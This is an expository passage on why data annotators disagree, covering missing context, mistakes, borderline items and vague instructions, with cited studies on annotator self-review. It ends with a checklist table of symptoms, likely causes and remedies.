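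Missing context is easier to detect, because researchers can supply it and see whether the disagreement ends. *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification* (2026) describes a project in which annotators classified the events that sentences describe. It attributes many of the hardest cases to annotators seeing each sentence on its own. In one case, they could not tell what kind of clapping the sentence described, which the rest of the document would normally have made clear.

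### Testing for mistakes with a second look

Asking people to review their own work can reveal mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a data set in which four annotators each labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and reason made sense, without knowing who had given them.

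Chew and colleagues then counted errors in two ways. When they counted departures from the consensus label, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for the others. Their model implies that a typical annotator's probability of error rises from about 6% to about 35%. When they instead counted labels that the annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs. So the annotators who disagreed with the majority about an ambiguous pair seem mostly to have stood by their answers, which suggests that many of those answers were not slips.

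The first result is partly circular, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to decide which pairs were ambiguous. The second is more informative, but people can also stand by a mistake. Chew and colleagues add that annotators may agree only because they share a rule of thumb or had the same training. Four people are too few to show how much annotators in general differ. Because the reviewers saw one another's reasons but no more of the original texts, the study can't separate missing context from borderline cases.

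Asking annotators the same questions again later takes little effort, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported checking whether annotators gave the same answers at different times. Most projects measure only whether annotators agree with one another. Agreement can't show that they are right, since they may all have misread the instructions in the same way.

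Treating every disagreement as a mistake can also harm the annotators. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who rejected the work of many annotators, and so did not pay them, because their labels disagreed. Disagreement on that scale more probably meant that the instructions were unclear or the items contained too little information, and replacing the annotators would not have fixed either problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed about more than 30% of the examples in two data sets of human preferences, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements.

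Clearer instructions often increase agreement among annotators. If an item is borderline, though, they do so by setting a cutoff, and that agreement doesn't show that other people would set the cutoff in the same place.

A project can keep these causes of disagreement apart by saving, for each item, every annotator's label, what the annotator could see, whether they changed their mind on review, and whether they thought more than one label applied. If it saves only the majority label, the disagreement is lost. If it saves only the share of annotators who chose each label, a model trained on the data may learn to give a label chosen by 60% of annotators a probability of 0.6, and its users may mistake a dispute about a word for chance.

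### Checklist

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People who have all seen the outcome still disagree about the answer | A vague word | Agree on a cutoff beforehand, or ask about several cutoffs |
| The answer is clear but no use to the person who asked | A cutoff that misses what they cared about | Start again from the decision they have to make |
| A betting price stays well between zero and a dollar after the event | Doubt about how the judges will rule | Name the judges, and give the event and the ruling separate probabilities |
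| Careful laboratories differ by more than their instruments' errors | An incomplete definition | Add detail to the definition before buying better instruments |
| An annotator rejects their own label on a second look | A mistake | Correct the label, and retrain the annotator if it happens often |
| Annotators agree once they see the whole document | Missing context | Supply the context from the start |
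| Annotators see the same context and stand by different labels | A borderline item or different standards | Keep every label, and let annotators say that more than one applies |
| More data improves the estimated probability, but single outcomes stay unpredictable | Chance, as far as anyone can tell | Report the probability and plan for each outcome |
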